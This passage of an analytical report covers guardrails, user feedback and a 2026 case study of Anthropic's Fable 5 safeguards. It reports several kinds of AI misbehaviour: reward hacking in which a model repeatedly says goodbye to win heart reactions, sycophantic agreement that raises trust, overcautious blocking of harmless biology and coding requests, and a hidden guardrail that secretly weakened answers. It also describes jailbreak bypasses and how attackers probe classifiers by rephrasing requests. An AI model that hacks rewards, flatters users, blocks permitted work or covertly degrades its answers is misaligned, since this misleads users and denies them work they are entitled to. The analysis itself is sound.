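| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart figures come from a live trial with at least a million messages for each version. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The helpfulness scores fell, and the safety scores fell by a similar amount for both trained versions, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained.

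The farewells are a case of reward hacking. Users often add a heart when they end a conversation happily, so the training rewarded messages that sounded like endings. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. A health assistant trained this way might say goodbye to the parent when it should have asked how many tablets the child had swallowed.

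The most important result for guardrails is that the heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of its training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. They also found the predictor poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

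Meta chose hearts partly because they seemed to reflect lasting satisfaction. New users who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. However, people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so increasing the number of hearts wouldn't necessarily make anyone stay. The predictor's scores correlated closely with the live results across ten earlier versions of the model (0.95). This shows that it could predict hearts, but doesn't establish that hearts are a good target.

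### Does flattery increase trust?

A developer who measures users' trust may not notice that a system is flattering them, because the evidence suggests that people often trust flattering systems more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 AI models with human advisers. On general personal questions, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than the humans did.

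The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute and imagined themselves in it. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. Instructions told the model to treat the participant's behaviour either as justified or as unjustified. Compared with participants whose model disapproved, those whose model approved gave these ratings:

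| Measure | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants described the approving model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. They apparently didn't recognise the approval as flattery, so warning them about flattery might not help much.

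The real-conflict experiment compared the flattering model with one instructed to find the participant's conduct unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference in trust may come from dislike of an unfair critic rather than from the flattery itself. A third group with a balanced adviser would have shown how much. The experiments also measured trust after a single session, and people might see through constant agreement after a few weeks.

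The effect of a model's agreement on trust depends on its tone. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* reports an experiment with 224 people that varied whether a model adapted its opinions to the user's and whether it paid compliments. Agreement seemed authentic and raised trust when the model's tone was neutral, but it made a complimentary model seem less authentic and lowered trust. Obvious flattery may therefore put people off, while agreement without compliments is harder to notice and earns more trust.

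Using users' feedback to adjust a guardrail is a problem when users dislike the guardrail. Someone who wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine may rate a health assistant highly for agreeing, trust it more and come back. Satisfaction, trust and reliance would all rise while the advice got worse.

### Safeguards for the loop

The operator can look for misses separately from complaints by keeping a set of harmful test requests, running every new version of the guardrail on them and refusing to release a version that misses noticeably more than the previous one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%, the operator needs about 430 harmful requests for each version, or fewer if both versions receive the same ones. It should also add new requests regularly, because a rule edited many times to pass a fixed set may fail on other requests.

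Expert reviewers can help when users and automated judges are both unreliable. A toxicologist can tell whether an answer about paracetamol would help a poisoner, and may recognise a question the classifier flagged as one nurses ask every day. Reviewers should see a random sample of answers that passed as well as the blocked requests that drew complaints. Uber hides the guardrail's decision from its judge model, which is worth doing with human experts too because they might otherwise defer to it.

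The operator should limit what ratings can change. Ratings could influence tone, length and the wording of refusals, where users are the best judges. A verified false block could prompt a rule change, but only if the new version passes the test for misses. No number of ratings or complaints alone should lower the threshold for questions about poisons. These limits also matter because people can send misleading reports. Uber caps how many examples any one source can contribute, which makes it harder for a single person to reshape the guardrail.

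Appeals let someone contest a particular block, and they give the operator more information than a thumbs-down because the person can explain what they needed. But companies rarely make appealing easy. The University of Chicago researchers examined the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and found that few explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision. Reddit users described generic explanations, slow appeals and different outcomes for identical requests. Social media platforms are little better, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Only Reddit and X described appeals when discussing moderation of AI-generated content, and neither explained how it would handle such content.

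The Chicago researchers recommend clearer policies, more useful explanations, and warnings instead of some blocks. These changes would probably help most people whose harmless requests are blocked. The researchers also suggest publishing how moderation decisions are made, including lists of banned terms. That is reasonable for an image generator that rejects ambiguous words, but a poisoner could use a complete list of triggers for questions about poisons to learn which words to avoid. The health assistant's operator could publish the topics it restricts and its reasons, but keep the exact triggers private.

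An appeal also has to be decided in time to be useful. A novelist can wait two days for a reviewer to unblock a murder scene, but a parent whose toddler has swallowed tablets can't. In that case, a successful appeal can only help parents who ask the same question later.

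## A deployed case: Claude Fable 5's safeguards in 2026

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic changed the guardrails on its Claude Fable models at least four times. According to the company, two of the changes increased false blocks and two reduced them. User complaints contributed to three of the changes, and a US government order led to the other.

### The launch in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer guardrails. At first, only a small group of vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, mainly to defend important software. Anyone could use Fable 5, but classifiers screened its requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and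 told the user. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the company's earlier weapons classifiers refused.

The rate was far higher for biologists. Anthropic deliberately sent almost all biology requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. This probably explains why Fable 5 refused the medical students' exam questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*.

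Anthropic gave its reasons in its *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models. In one test, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI expert and Mythos 5 for 16 hours to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but there were only six teams, and none worked without the model. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. The same skills could also help someone design a disease. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models.

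According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), building a classifier that could better distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The company released the model with a crude classifier instead, because it considered misuse potentially catastrophic and a fallback to Opus 4.8 merely frustrating.

Users soon found that the guardrails blocked harmless requests. Silicon Canals reported that when asked what a prion (a kind of misfolded protein) is, Fable 5 handed the question to the weaker model. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that the system rerouted his routine work responding to attacks. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

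*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the guardrails also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also begun keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days to detect attacks that span many requests and to find false blocks, which led some evaluators to withhold their private test questions. With fewer independent tests, it is harder for users to judge how far to trust the model.

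The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the broad blocks in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable without strong guardrails, so the realistic alternative to losing it on 5% of requests was having only Opus on all of them. On this view, a biologist sent back to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than the week before.

That argument works best for people using Anthropic's own apps, where the fallback was automatic. Developers who connected their software to Fable 5 received a refusal and a reason unless they had set up a fallback themselves. If the health assistant had run on Fable 5 in June without a fallback, most of its users would have received no answer.

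### Weakened answers that users couldn't see

Fable 5 had another guardrail, which Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, rather than Opus 4.8, but the guardrail made its answers less useful without notifying the user, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

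Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore the ban.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, several of whom Goldman (2026) quotes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase its power over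 them.

These objections concern both the restriction and its secrecy, but Anthropic gave way only on the secrecy. Within 48 hours it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction altogether. Mowshowitz thought a company could legitimately stop competitors from using its product to catch up, whether for safety or business reasons.

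The company also warned that making the guardrail visible would mean more false blocks for a time. This is because when blocks are visible, someone trying to get around the guardrail can rephrase a request, see whether the system blocks it, and try again. If a classifier misses 1% of rephrased harmful requests, the person will need about 100 attempts on average and will know immediately when one has worked. If the system secretly weakens the flagged answers instead, the person would have to test each of the 100 answers to find the good one. For AI development, that could mean running expensive training experiments.

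To make visible probing ten times harder, the developer would have to reduce the miss rate to 0.1%. With the same classifier, that means accepting more false blocks. One AI researcher reported, perhaps jokingly, that Fable helped as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". If such tricks can defeat a guardrail, it has to cover a wider range of requests, so that a request disguised well enough to pass is no longer very useful.

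The 0.03% figure leaves out the harm that secrecy does to trust. Anyone who received a poor answer about machine learning could suspect that Anthropic had weakened it, and had no way to check. Mowshowitz argued that a visible fallback on 0.3% of requests, ten times as many, would do less damage than a hidden one that made people worry about 3%. He gave those numbers as an illustration, but the reasoning is sound. A visible fallback lets users limit their distrust to certain topics and to answers labelled as Opus's. If the weakening is hidden, users can't tell which answers it affects, so they may distrust good answers and rely on bad ones.

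Mowshowitz also pointed out that every AI company's training inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, so complete visibility is impossible. However, a model that training has made worse at a task still gives the best answer it can, whereas Fable 5 was meant to give some users worse answers than it could while appearing to help them normally.

### Suspension and return

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The health assistant's operator would have needed another model that day, whatever guardrail settings it had chosen.

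Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable 5's guardrails and made it identify weaknesses in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

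Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how much more often. The 99% applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how many harmful cybersecurity requests the guardrail catches overall.

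Judged only by the harm it prevented, this was a poor trade. If every other model could provide the same help, blocking it in Fable 5 would stop few attackers and interrupt programmers' ordinary work more often. But the missed requests had contributed to a suspension that left all users without the model for nearly three weeks. Avoiding another suspension may have been worth many false blocks for both users and Anthropic. The comparison with other models also comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor.

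Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, so a bypass that reaches only these requests unlocks little of value. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much wider than for any earlier model, and it argued that all the bypasses reported by the end of June were minor. It proposed that companies score each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, but a simple miss rate would count it the same as a bypass that gave an attacker a new capability.

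### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It revised the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, as it had done with its earlier Constitutional Classifiers, which were also far too strict at first. It consulted experts inside and outside the company.

In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected the largest improvement on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and said clinicians would get more help too. By then, flagged biology requests went to a newer model, Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer them because it considers that model less dangerous in biology.

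Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards two months after the launch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the excessive blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. Little changed for people working in virology, toxicology or molecular design, because Anthropic kept sending requests in those fields to Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

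Many of these people have good reasons to ask. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. Anthropic argues for blocking such work because skilled attackers can disguise a weapons project as this kind of research. If so, rewriting the rules won't separate the two, because the requests may be identical. Anthropic instead verifies who is asking.

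In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These results could be very different. Suppose the launch classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 600 of them on elementary and medical questions. Cutting all of them by 85% would leave 150, while cutting only the 600 by 85% would leave 490, most of them for researchers.

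### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity guardrail in Fable 5.1, released on September 1. It said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because of a more precise classifier and partly because of a new policy that let users ask Fable to find weaknesses in software, but not to write exploits for them. Finding weaknesses was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. The announcement also describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, but some of it came from allowing requests that Anthropic had previously meant to block.

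Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to people whose work the guardrails still blocked, through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, says that both programmes were recently expanded and that Fable keeps strong biology and cybersecurity guardrails.

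The table compares the guardrails at launch with the current ones, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes:

| Request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday medical and biology questions | Opus 4.8 usually answered | Fable usually answers |
| Virology, toxicology, drug design | Opus 4.8 answered | Opus 5 answers a large share |
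| Building exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 answered | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Developing frontier language models | Fable gave a secretly weakened answer | Opus 5 answers a narrow set of requests, with a notice |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 answered if flagged as distillation | Blocked, with no fallback |

After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger another fallback, so Anthropic suggests editing it. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

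Users may not be able to tell what to edit, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A programmer's question could trigger a fallback because of a document the programmer never opened.

Where usage is billed, Anthropic also charges for requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier model development block before Fable has written anything. Anthropic says this disrupts coordinated attacks by making each probe cost money. A scientist whose harmless question is blocked pays too, and pays separately for the answer from Opus. Anthropic limits these charges to the topics where it says false blocks are rarest, but doesn't say how often they occur.

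### Misses, trust and users who left

Most published evidence on misses concerns cybersecurity. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Anthropic reported no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity guardrail.

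In its August announcement, Anthropic said only that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. Neither this announcement nor September's gives a miss rate from before or after the change. If the old classifier caught 99% of harmful requests and the new one caught 98%, both would fit that description, but misses would have doubled. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from letting more through. Users' reports of mistaken fallbacks can't show the miss rates either. Anthropic could publish both rates without revealing which wordings get past the classifier, and it published vulnerability rates for its earlier weapons classifiers.

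There appear to be no published figures on how the guardrails affected trust in Fable 5. *I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026) includes a July poll in which 36% of 168 votes were for the view that Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard, while 39% were for having no problems. The voters were self-selected readers of an article critical of Claude. Grush's own complaints are mostly about other Claude models, including one that refused to help with a story and then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation. He suspected that Anthropic had tightened its guardrails to satisfy the government, but had no direct evidence.

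The evidence that people left Claude is just as weak. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, but that doesn't show they left. He gave no numbers, and his company benefits when customers use several models.

Anthropic could get better evidence from its own records. The looser biology classifier reached Anthropic's apps and developer platform on August 6, before it reached customers using Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic could compare how biology users' activity changed on each platform during that gap. If activity rose only where the classifier had changed, the old classifier had probably been driving people away.
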